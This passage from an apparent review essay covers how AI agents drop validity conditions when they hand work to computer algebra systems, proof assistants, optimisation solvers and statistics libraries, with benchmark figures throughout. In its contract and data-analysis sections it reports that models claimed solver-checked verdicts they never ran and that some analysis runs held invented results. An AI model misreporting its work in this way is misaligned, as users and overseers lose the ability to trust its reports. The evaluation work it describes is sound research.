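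Mathematica and Maple take a third approach. They add a *guard*, a condition that the denominator is not 0, so f/g = 0 becomes "g ≠ 0 and f = 0". This gives the right answer for the running example, but Brown shows that the result can depend on how the user phrases the question. "1/x = 0" becomes "x ≠ 0 and 1 = 0", which is never true. The equivalent "not (1/x ≠ 0)" becomes "not (x ≠ 0 and 1 ≠ 0)", which is true at x = 0. Mathematica's `Resolve`, which O-Forge uses to check inequalities, adds guards this way, so two encodings that look equivalent to an agent could get opposite answers.

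Brown's own proposal is *fair satisfiability*. When a denominator is 0, the comparison containing it counts as neither true nor false, and a solution is acceptable only if the whole formula comes out true either way. For example, x = 1 satisfies "x ≥ 0 or 1/(x - 1) ≤ 0", because the first part alone makes the formula true. But x = 1 doesn't satisfy the running example, whose only comparison then has a zero denominator. Brown also gives an algorithm that removes divisions from a formula without changing whether it is fairly satisfiable.

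This fits ordinary practice well when the goal is to find solutions, but it is less useful for finding missing conditions. Under Brown's definition, a simple claim about every x fails only if it has a counterexample that doesn't involve division by zero. So "x/x = 1 for every x" counts as true, and an agent would get no hint that it should mention x ≠ 0.

### The reply from logic

People who build proof assistants mostly regard x/0 = 0 as harmless. Paulson (2021) points out in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that it removes conditions from many common laws. For instance, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds even when z is 0, because both sides are 0, so anyone who uses the law in a proof no longer has to show that z is nonzero. Some laws still need their condition, such as a/a = 1, which the Lean community documentation lists with the requirement a ≠ 0.

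The saving can be larger in advanced mathematics. In a thread on Lean Zulip (2023), a discussion forum for Lean users, Sebastien Gouezel gave the example of the change-of-variables formula for integrals. Lean sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, so both sides of the formula are 0 when the integral doesn't exist, and users can apply the formula without first checking that it does.

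Kerber asked on the Isabelle mailing list about leaving 1/0 unspecified in a proof assistant too. René Thiemann replied that several useful equations would then need extra conditions. The simplest way of doing this would still allow a proof that 5/0 = 2/0, since both would equal the same unknown number.

Paulson's main argument is that the convention can't affect a theorem whose statement contains no division, even if its proof divides by zero. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses only addition, powers and inequality. If a theorem's statement does contain division, assuming that the denominator is nonzero restores its ordinary meaning. For example, "if x ≠ 1, then (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = x + 1" means the same under every convention.

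Stricter alternatives make proofs harder to write. Earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was nonzero for every division, which made it awkward to replace one expression with an equal one. The PVS system generates such requirements as separate statements to prove. *Free logics* let users reason directly about whether a term is defined, but Paulson wrote on the Isabelle list that they are tiresome, because users generally have to show that every part of a large expression is defined. On Lean Zulip (2026), James Hanson objected to doing without the idea of undefined terms, arguing that mathematicians talk about undefined quantities all the time.

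Much of the disagreement comes from the different jobs the tools do. Brown wants a solver to return solutions that a mathematician would accept, while Paulson defends proofs of statements that someone wrote with the convention in mind. His defence is convincing for those proofs, but an agent that translates a user's question may leave out the hypothesis that the defence relies on.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

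Suppose an agent asks Lean to prove that (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = x + 1 for every real x. The proof fails because Lean defines division by zero as 0, so at x = 1 the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. The convention helps in this case, since the failure may lead the agent to notice that the condition x ≠ 1 is missing.

Suppose the claim is x^2/x = x for every real x. In ordinary mathematics it needs the condition x ≠ 0. In Lean both sides are 0 at x = 0, so the agent can prove the claim without the condition. To prove a claim with an SMT solver, the agent asks for a counterexample and accepts the claim if none exists. Here the solver can give 0/0 any value, so it can return x = 0 with 0/0 = 1 as a counterexample, and the proof fails. Leaving the value of division by zero open therefore makes false solutions easier to find, but makes claims that lack a needed condition harder to prove.

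The kernel's approval applies only to the formal statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for errors in the formal statements of five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Their software flagged a division whenever it couldn't prove automatically that the divisor was nonzero. Across 13 released versions of these sets, with 10,318 problems in total, it produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero. The full version of FormalMATH, the largest set, has 5,560 problems and accounted for 1,127 of the division-by-zero warnings.

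These numbers are not error rates. Several versions are copies or subsets of the same problems, and one problem can produce several warnings. The software also misses about 40% of the valid guards. Of 55 warnings checked by hand from one set, ProverBench, 42 had no guard and 13 were false alarms, but this sample also included warnings about subtraction and other functions. The paper gives two different totals for division warnings in ProverBench, 81 and 187. An unguarded division can also be harmless, as in the law for (x + y)/z.

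One problem in the paper shows how a convention can change a statement. It gives the formula P = t^2 - 12t + 180 and asks when P is 160. The answer is t = 2. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where Lean replaces any negative result of a subtraction with 0. At t = 2, 4 - 24 becomes 0, so P is 180 instead of 160, and the correct answer makes the formal statement false.

A convention can also make a statement true for the wrong reason. A FormalMATH problem assumes that, for every positive whole number n, certain terms indexed by the divisors of n add up to 2^n. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the premise becomes 0 = 1. Anything follows from a false premise, so a prover can "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

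A one-letter error can leave out a needed condition. In the Lean version of Erdős problem 480, someone wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in translating mathematics into Lean, gives an omitted b ≠ 0 as its example of a missing premise.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed until a prover exploits them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference before then.

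Asking a language model to compare the two statements can help, but it produces many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 91% and 24%. An agent could use such a check to decide which statements a person should read, but a warning alone would not be enough to show that a condition is missing.

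## Conditions missing from what the model gives the solver

Planning and scheduling solvers have the same weakness as provers. If the agent leaves a constraint out of the encoding, the solver's best answer may be impossible in practice.

Suppose a school asks an agent for the cheapest way to take 140 pupils on a trip. A coach seats 50 and costs £500, a minibus seats 15 and costs £180, and the hire company has only two coaches. The solver's answer depends on what the agent writes:

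| Encoding | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 2 coaches, 3 minibuses | £1,540 |
| limit of two coaches missing | 3 coaches | £1,500 |
| whole-number requirement missing | 2 coaches, 2⅔ minibuses | £1,480 |
| extra rule that all vehicles are the same type | 10 minibuses | £1,800 |

Every answer is correct for its encoding. But the school can't hire a third coach or two-thirds of a minibus, and hiring ten minibuses would cost £260 more than necessary.

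### What the user allows and what the encoding allows

The *reference feasible set* contains every plan that meets the user's real requirements. The solver searches only the *encoded feasible set*, which contains every plan that meets the constraints the agent wrote.

Leaving out a constraint can only enlarge the set of plans the encoding allows. The lowest cost then falls or stays the same, and the solver may choose a plan that the user's requirements rule out. If the model instead adds a constraint, any plan the solver returns is still valid because the set can only shrink, but it may not be the lowest-cost plan. If no plans are left, the solver wrongly reports that the problem has no solution.

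An agent can write a single encoding that allows extra decisions and also excludes permitted ones. *ORSMT* (2026), which compares the mathematics a model writes with the code meant to implement it, reports 1,905 faulty outputs. Of these, 1,114 allowed extra decisions and 1,232 excluded permitted ones, so at least 441 did both.

A missing constraint doesn't always change the answer. With 130 pupils, the cheapest plan is two coaches and two minibuses for £1,360, whether or not the agent includes the coach limit, because three coaches would cost £1,500. Someone who tests the program on that trip will see the right answer, but if the school reuses the program for 140 pupils, it will get the impossible plan.

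Some omissions do cause an error. If the agent leaves out both the coach limit and the rule that numbers can't be negative, the solver can keep replacing ten minibuses with three coaches, saving £300 each time. It will then report that the cost has no lower limit, so the agent can at least tell that something is wrong.

### How combinatorial encodings fail

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* measured these failures on 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling, routing and packing. Each problem came with many *instances*, which are versions with particular numbers. Three models wrote programs to solve them, and a reference checker tested the solutions. The detailed error analysis covers 2,565 instances and programs that used OR-Tools, a free optimisation library:

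| Model | Wrong answers | Broke a reference constraint | Valid but not optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 469 (18.3%) | 393 | 68 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 256 (10.0%) | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 214 (8.3%) | 188 | 19 | 7 |

Of the 939 wrong answers, 837 broke a constraint in the reference. The encodings that produced those 837 must have allowed something the reference did not, so being too strict cannot have been their only error.

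The researchers then read the programs for the twelve problems with the most failures of this kind, which by their count covered 750 of the 837. All of these were translation errors, with the following causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model skipped one or two constraints in a long description | 38% | several scheduling and grid puzzles |
| The output didn't follow the checker's convention | 36% | all three models showed an unmatched pair in a kidney exchange as matched to itself, which the checker rejects |
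| The model used a template for a more familiar problem | 16% | a shopping route had to visit every city, although the task allowed skipping some |
| The model misread a special value in the data | 10% | a fuel cost of 0 meant a free move, but the model read it as no connection |

Only the skipped constraints are clearly lost conditions. Other failures involved output conventions that the problem descriptions rarely explained. For example, a person might accept a kidney-exchange answer that shows an unmatched pair as matched to itself. Skipped constraints caused 38% of the failures, or 282, which is about 4% of the 7,695 runs in the pool. These figures are rough because the researchers mostly assigned one main cause to each problem, and their counts for the twelve problems add up to 736 rather than 750.

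Each model had up to four rounds to repair its program, but the checks between rounds tested only whether the program ran, finished in time and returned output in the right format, so they couldn't detect a skipped constraint. If a description has nine constraints and the program includes seven, the solver can satisfy those seven and report success.

All three models failed on some of the same problems. On a puzzle called Coin Grid, for example, each failed 25 times. The paper takes this as evidence that the wording of the problem is partly responsible. If so, another model asked to rewrite the encoding may well omit the same condition.

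### Constraints added for speed

Models also add constraints to speed up the search. One common technique is *symmetry breaking*. If two minibuses are identical, an agent can require minibus 1 to carry at least as many pupils as minibus 2, so that the solver doesn't consider the same plan twice with the labels swapped. But if minibus 1 has fewer seats, the rule may exclude the best plan.

Symmetry breaking is therefore valid only if the objects are interchangeable. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* found that models rarely checked this. The study tested a prompt that asked for efficient programs and suggested techniques such as symmetry breaking. Accuracy fell on 33% to 46% of the problems where models used one type of symmetry-breaking constraint in MiniZinc, a language for describing constraint problems.

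The same prompt also led models to guess limits on the answer. On problems where DeepSeek-V3.2 did this with OR-Tools, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 2.8 points on problems where it added limits, because its limits were usually correct. Across all problems, the prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with OR-Tools from 43.9% to 36.5%, while the other two models improved by less than one point.

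### Programs that run and formulations that are right

The widest published gap between running and being right comes from Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*. They wrote 190 problems in which a retailer decides what to order and when, subject to storage limits, expiry dates, delivery times and other rules that affect one another. An answer counted as correct if its total cost was within 0.01% of the reference, or 1% for one group of problems. The researchers also ran the models on MAMO-ComplexLP, an existing set of shorter problems:

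| Model | Problems | Program returned a solution | Answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | retail | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | retail | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MAMO-ComplexLP | 93.6% | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MAMO-ComplexLP | 94.1% | 70.4% |

The gap of about 90 points is for one model on one hard set of problems, where 0.5% is one correct answer out of 190. On the shorter problems, the same model's gap was about 34 points. That is still a lot of silent failures, but quoting the 90-point gap as typical would be a mistake.

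The retail prompts describe the business and give the data, but deliberately leave out boundary conditions and warnings about common mistakes. The model has to supply the missing conditions itself. For example, the reference solution starts with no old stock. If an encoding doesn't set this stock to zero, the solver can set it to as much as the shop needs, and the total cost falls to almost nothing.

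Other errors on this set don't come from missing conditions. In pilot tests, four leading models reversed the direction of product substitution about 35% of the time, which let the wrong product replace the other. Some mismatches may come from reasonable readings of the prompt. For example, the reference charges no storage cost for items in their last week before expiry, so a model that charges it will get a different total.

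Lian and colleagues tried to improve the results with a more structured prompt, automatic repairs and a test that changes an input, such as storage capacity, to see whether the answer changes. With all three, every program from Claude Opus 4.6 returned a solution, but only 31.1% were correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) further develops this kind of input-changing test.

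### Stated rules and implied ones

Some constraints are stated in the user's request, such as "choose exactly two sites", while others are only implied. A manager who asks for a staff rota may not say that people on leave can't work, or that only qualified staff can cover certain shifts, because any colleague would know. The solver applies these rules only if the agent adds them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, provide the largest set of expert judgements on such errors. Thirteen models each wrote a mathematical model and a program for 484 optimisation problems. Experts compared all 6,292 outputs with verified references, and looked for missing elements that they could infer from the problem as well as for mistakes in what the model wrote. They used four broad categories:

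| Category | Outputs with an error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 (17.9%) | a number of items can be a fraction |
| Implementation | 675 (10.7%) | the program omits a constraint that the written model includes |
| Constraints | 571 (9.1%) | "exactly two" becomes "at most two" |
| Objective | 92 (1.5%) | a sign error reverses the goal |

These categories only partly indicate whether a lost condition was stated or implied. A model that allows a fraction of an item has usually missed an implied condition, while one that weakens "exactly two" has changed a stated rule. An implementation error can lose a condition that the model had written down correctly. The variable category also includes other mistakes, such as defining the wrong quantities to decide, so the labels can't be used to count how often a model omitted a whole-number requirement, a ban on negative values or an upper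 limit.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of earlier research, ranks the errors differently, with missing or incorrect constraints first, especially those that depend on implicit knowledge of the field, and wrong variable types second. The choice of problems may explain some of the difference, because almost half of the 484 problems in *OptArgus* come from the MamoEasyLP set, and easier problems probably have fewer constraints to omit.

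Li and colleagues also report that 4,788 outputs across the thirteen models gave the same optimal value as the reference, but experts found a structural error in 580 of them, or about 12%. The rate ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained specifically for optimisation. These outputs are like the program for the 130-pupil trip, which gives the right cost for that trip even though it lacks the coach limit.

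Experts found at least one error in about a third of all outputs, but this rate doesn't apply to the strongest models. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the problems were so easy for them that they would have made too few errors to study. One weak model, Qwen3-4b, accounted for 397 of the 675 implementation errors.

Peran and colleagues report that the reference answers supplied with common optimisation benchmarks contain errors in 15% to 54% of cases. A model may therefore lose marks for including a condition that the reference wrongly omits.

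Li and colleagues also built an automatic reviewer, in which several copies of a model check different parts of the encoding. It raised a false alarm on about 15% of the correct references, compared with 52% for a single model. On the real outputs, it scored 0.58 for detecting constraint errors, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. An agent could use such a reviewer to choose which encodings a person should read, but the reviewer would still miss many omissions.

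### Contracts: added assumptions and overlooked constraints

Legal contracts leave much unstated, so they are a good test of whether models add assumptions as well as drop them. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a passage from a confidentiality agreement and a claim about it, and asked whether the passage proved the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

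One passage allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim to be checked is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so the correct label is "neither". Under the existing labels for these contracts, claims often counted as following despite such gaps. When the researchers relabelled the claims by strict logic, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to "neither".

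In one method, the model translated the passage and claim into logic, and the SMT solver Z3 checked them. The translations sometimes added assumptions that the contract didn't support. One translation added rules about permissions and about obligations that continue after the agreement ends, although the passage only required a party to return materials on request. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included an instruction to write out the assumptions of the legal context. Z3 treats every added assumption as true.

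Z3 also found constraints that the models missed when asked to reason about the same logical formulas. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Z3 correctly found that the passage proved or contradicted the claim, while the model did not. Models had particular trouble when a rule about every item was nested inside a statement that something exists, as in "there is a recipient who must return every document".

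Z3 also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less likely to accept an unsupported claim. This error occurred in 20.3% of cases when the model judged directly from the text, compared with 3.9% when the answer came from Z3. Overall accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. But the other four models were less accurate with Z3, partly because they often wrote programs that didn't run. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 23.6% of the results were still unusable after three repair attempts.

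Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 83.0%, when it judged the logical formulas itself. The prompt for this method told models to run the solver to reach their verdict, but Wang and colleagues found that models often gave a verdict without running it, and that running the code gave a different verdict. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. A user reading such an answer could easily believe that a solver had checked it.

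### When delegation is still worth the risk

A solver can lose a condition only if the encoding lacks it, whereas a program that does its own search can also break conditions that the model remembered. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* tested this by having the models write complete search programs in Python, without a solver. The checker accepted fewer of the solutions that these programs returned:

| Model | Accepted without a solver | Accepted with OR-Tools |
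|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 87.8% |

All three models also solved more instances overall with OR-Tools, so in this study delegation was clearly the better choice despite the missing constraints.

Delegation helps most when the text states the rules and the hard part is searching for a solution. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The model solved 28.2% by reasoning in words and 71.7% by writing constraints for a Python solver. The clues in these puzzles state almost everything that matters, and the solver can try combinations and go back when one fails.

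The result was very different on EntailmentBank, a set of questions about whether a conclusion follows from everyday and scientific facts. GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in words but only 27.4% when it wrote the facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. According to He and Wang, people understand such facts using unwritten rules, which the model's programs often omitted.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of problem, because the prompt for the best puzzle result included a worked example of a good encoding and the Prolog prompt for EntailmentBank had none. Without an example, Prolog solved only 28.9% of the puzzles, hardly more than reasoning in words did. So the quality of the encoding mattered even when the rules were explicit.

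Delegation also helps with precise arithmetic. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 engineering problems described in words. When the models answered directly, their average error ranged from 77% to 126% of the true value. In the other method, the model wrote an equation f(x) = 0 and a starting guess, and a solver repeatedly improved the guess using Newton's method:

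x_new = x - f(x)/f'(x).

This reduced the average error to between 23% and 30%. The improvement was largest in electronics, at 93%, because the equations contain exponentials that turn a small mistake into a large one. In fluid mechanics it was only 7%, since the models already estimated the answers well. The direct prompt asked for just a number, so the models might have done better if they had been allowed to show their working.

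An average error of 23% is too large to come from rounding. Much of it could come from a few very wrong answers, which a wrong equation or a poor starting guess can produce. For example, some of the problems use the van der Waals equation to find the volume of a gas. At low enough temperatures, this equation can have three solutions: one for the liquid, one for the gas and one between them that is physically unstable. Newton's method returns whichever solution it reaches from the starting guess. The equation f(x) = 0 doesn't include the condition that the volume must be that of the gas, so the solver can return the volume of the liquid with no sign of an error.

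## Statistical procedures run when their assumptions fail

A statistics library will calculate a p-value from almost any columns of numbers, whether or not they suit the test. If an agent chooses an unsuitable test, the conclusion may be false even though the arithmetic is right.

### What a p-value assumes

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there is no real effect and the test's assumptions hold. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect and *reject the null hypothesis*, the claim that there is no effect. But a false assumption can also produce a small p-value.

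Four assumptions matter here:

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | observations don't share influences that make them alike | a standard error that allows for groups |
| Normality | the values, or the errors around a fitted line, roughly follow a bell curve | a rank-based test |
| Equal variance | the groups being compared are equally spread out | Welch's t-test |
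| No dominant outliers | a few extreme points don't decide the result | a rank-based test |

A function's defaults can determine whether an agent relies on one of these assumptions. The t-test function in SciPy, a Python library, assumes equal variances by default, while R's `t.test` doesn't. The same two columns of data can therefore give different p-values in Python and R.

Checking an assumption may not establish that it holds, either. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, explains that the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality often misses real departures in small samples and flags unimportant ones in large samples. An agent that runs the test on twelve measurements and detects no departure has therefore not shown that the data are normally distributed.

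### An experiment on whole classes

Suppose a researcher tries a new teaching method in 30 classes and the usual method in another 30, with 20 pupils per class. Pupils taught the new way score 1.44 points higher on a test with a standard deviation of 10. An agent receives a table with one row per pupil and runs an ordinary z-test on the two averages. With 600 pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/600), or about 0.58. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 2.5, and p is about 0.012.

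But pupils in a class share a teacher, so their scores are probably alike. Write ρ for the correlation between two pupils in the same class, n for the class size and σ^2 for the variance of a single score. The variance of a class average is then

(σ^2/n) × (1 + ρ(n - 1)).

The ordinary formula leaves out the second factor, the *design effect*, and gives only σ^2/n. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, credits the design effect to the survey statistician Kish. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.70, so z falls to about 1.47 and p rises to about 0.14. The evidence for the new method is therefore weak, although it looked good under the ordinary formula.

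A much smaller correlation would also have changed the conclusion, since any ρ above about 0.033 raises p above 0.05. If ρ were 0.1 and the new method had no effect, the ordinary test would still report a significant difference in about 25% of such experiments instead of 5%.

The estimated difference is 1.44 points either way, so it does not reveal the mistake. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which addresses the same problem in its own data, notes that such a mistake is hard to catch by inspection because it narrows the interval but leaves the estimate unchanged.

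The correction depends on how the researcher assigned the treatment. If each class had contained pupils taught both ways, much of the teacher's influence would have cancelled out in the comparison. If the table has a column for the class, an agent can find out how the treatment was assigned by checking whether it varies within any class. Without that column, the agent has to ask the user.

Corrected standard errors also require enough clusters, because they tend to be too small when there are few. *GYROval* gives about 50 as a usual minimum, which the 60 classes here satisfy.

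### P-Bench

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that test whether agents choose a suitable statistical method. Each task gives the agent a research question, a data file and a description of the study, but doesn't name a method. The agent writes and runs R code over several turns, then reports its method, a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis.

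The tasks come from economics papers, biology papers and medical statistics teaching materials. For each one, the researchers reran the original analysis, using its published code where available or rebuilding it from the paper's description. They discarded results they couldn't reproduce. They score the agent against an *answer key*, a reference result taken from the log of the rerun rather than from the text of the paper. Statistically trained reviewers then checked every task.

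The researchers also altered some data files to plant problems, including outliers, unequal variance and clustered observations. They classed a task as hard if it had a planted problem or needed a method that calls for careful assumption checks, such as Cox regression for survival times. This put 222 tasks in the hard group and 203 in the easy group.

P-Bench has two scores. *Raw* requires only that the agent reach the same decision as the answer key at the 0.05 level. *Strict* also requires the two p-values to be similar, meaning that their corresponding z-scores in a two-sided test differ by less than 0.5. For example, if the key's p-value is 0.012, its z-score is about 2.5, so the agent's p-value must lie between roughly 0.003 and 0.046.

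The results for models that the researchers did not train, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.9% | 45.0% | 59.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
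| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1% | 26.3% | 37.4% | 18.2% |

A Raw score of 58.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing between the two possible decisions would score about 50% if the keys were evenly split.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of the sample that is cancer cells. It identified a few outliers in the data but still ran a linear regression and reported an association. The outliers had pulled the regression line towards themselves and made the association look highly significant. Spearman's test, which limits the influence of outliers by replacing each value with its rank, showed no significant association.

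The extreme points might be recording errors, or they might be real tumours with unusually many mutations. If they are real, an agent could perhaps defend using regression, but it should still tell the user that the result depends on a few tumours.

### What a mismatch with the key can mean

GPT-5.4 probably ignored an assumption in fewer hard tasks than the roughly 70% its Strict score might suggest. Its Strict score was also about 28 points below Raw on the easy tasks, none of which has a planted problem. Something other than an ignored assumption must therefore often move the p-value away from the key.

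Sometimes the agent simply fails to complete the analysis. Miao and colleagues examined one run of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each task, which gave 301 failures under the Strict score:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Operational failure | 185 |
| Wrong choice of method | 50 |
| Other | 66 |

This is a small, old model, and stronger ones probably have fewer operational failures. It passed Strict on 12.1% of the tasks with planted problems and 33.8% of the rest, so the problems seem to have made the tasks harder, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

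An agent may also have used a different but still defensible method. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of three datasets, they gave every agent the same hypothesis to test and the same quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for problems such as invented results. The remaining runs still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, partly because they calculated standard errors differently. On American election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. Some of this spread is artificial, because certain prompts told the agent to look for supporting results.

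In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. For some hypotheses, one decision about method explained nearly all the variation in the agents' estimates.

Miao and colleagues accept that several methods may be defensible for the same task. Their reviewers checked that each key matched its source, but a match doesn't make the original analysis the only reasonable one. A key can also depend on a choice the agent can't know about. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a gene-expression task, from another test set, whose reference program adjusted for sex although the instructions never mentioned it.

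An agent can also match the reference result while ignoring a validity condition. One P-Bench task uses a trial of phone-based therapy for older people in India, with 3,009 observations from 1,113 participants. The reference analysis accounts for repeated measurements of the same person and gives p = 0.876. If an agent treated all the rows as independent and estimated much the same effect, its standard error would have to be more than twelve times too small for the result to become significant, so the agent would almost certainly pass Raw. It could well pass Strict too, since any p-value above about 0.51 is close enough.

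### Scoring the assumptions themselves

To measure lost assumptions directly, a test would have to score whether the agent checked the right condition and acted on what it found. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, come close in places. Their closed part has 404 questions on 18 topics, and GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly. Scores were lower on the two topics nearest to assumption checks:

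| Topic | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether data follow a given distribution | 30 | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Whether variances differ | 20 | 45.0% | 45.0% |

These questions test whether a model can carry out a check when the question calls for one. StatABench's practical tasks give a model little opportunity to show that it can notice when a check is needed. The prompts used to write these tasks required each problem to be solvable with a single function call, so an agent gains nothing by first checking normality and then choosing between two tests.

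A language model judges the 30 modelling projects in the open part of StatABench. "Assumptions and justification" is one of the five items it scores, but Zhu and colleagues publish only the combined score. A report could also do well on that item by listing sensible assumptions without testing any of them against the data.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) had models commit to a study design before seeing the data, with separate entries for clustering and other assumptions. At first, only 23 of the 187 designs (12.3%) had no serious mismatch with the reference. That number rose to 55 after the researchers stopped scoring the entry for inference conventions, and to 140 (74.9%) after they removed mismatches on points that the task description hadn't settled. The designs stayed the same while the scoring changed, so the final pass rate is weak evidence of how often models neglect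 an assumption.

Another part of the study scored finished analyses. Of 426 that ran without error, 66 (15.5%) failed. In 40 of these, the estimated effect differed from the reference by more than 50%, and in the other 26 the scorer found no usable estimate. This score doesn't depend on the standard error, so an agent that made the mistake in the classroom example would pass. In a separate set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models matched the reference estimate in 21.1% of cases, but matched both the estimate and its standard error in only 15.0%. The models had not been told which conventions to use for the standard error, so some of that difference may reflect reasonable choices.

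*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) covers the most recent models and tests whether an agent declines to answer when the assumptions don't support an estimate. Each task has a story describing what affects what, and a data file generated to match. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil drainage affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Comparing irrigated with unirrigated fields would therefore mix the effect of irrigation with the effect of drainage.

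The subsidy can help as an *instrument* if it affects erosion only through irrigation. But not every farmer responds to a subsidy, so finding the average effect across all fields requires another assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere. Software for this method returns a number whether or not that assumption holds. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be estimated when it couldn't, usually because there was an instrument.

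All twelve models worked out the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, so they had the information they needed, but models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on questions with a right-or-wrong answer, including those it should decline, with 96.1% on a realistic set of tasks and 90.4% on a harder set. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% and 85.4%, but its score on the realistic set includes some refusals by the provider's safety system.

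Even the best models' 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Three quarters of the misses occurred because the interval was too narrow, not because it was centred in the wrong place. Ignoring clustering in the data also makes intervals too narrow, although these tasks vary measurement noise rather than clustering.

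## How models treat the result a tool returns

An agent can still detect a lost condition after the tool returns its result. In the running example, it could check x = 1 against the original fraction. If the agent repeats the result without checking it, the user gets a wrong answer even though the tool carried out the request correctly.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to count how often models drop a validity condition after calling a computer algebra system. Such a study would need problems with known exceptional cases, a record of every call, and a way to check each final answer against the conditions. Existing studies include only some of these.

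### The nearest studies of computer algebra

In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) tested 15 models on 133 research-level problems, once without tools and once with up to 15 tool calls per problem, mainly to SageMath, a free computer algebra system. Every model solved more problems with the tools, with an average gain of 9.7 percentage points. The best model, GPT-5.5, rose from 67.7% to 75.2%. The agents often used SageMath to solve equations and simplify expressions, which gave them many opportunities to lose a validity condition.

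The tool errors in this study are calls that crashed or timed out. SageMath raised 2,547 exceptions, mostly because of faulty code, such as a program that used an earlier call's variable, which no longer existed. A call that returns x = 1 for x + 1 = 2 raises no exception, so it would count as a success.

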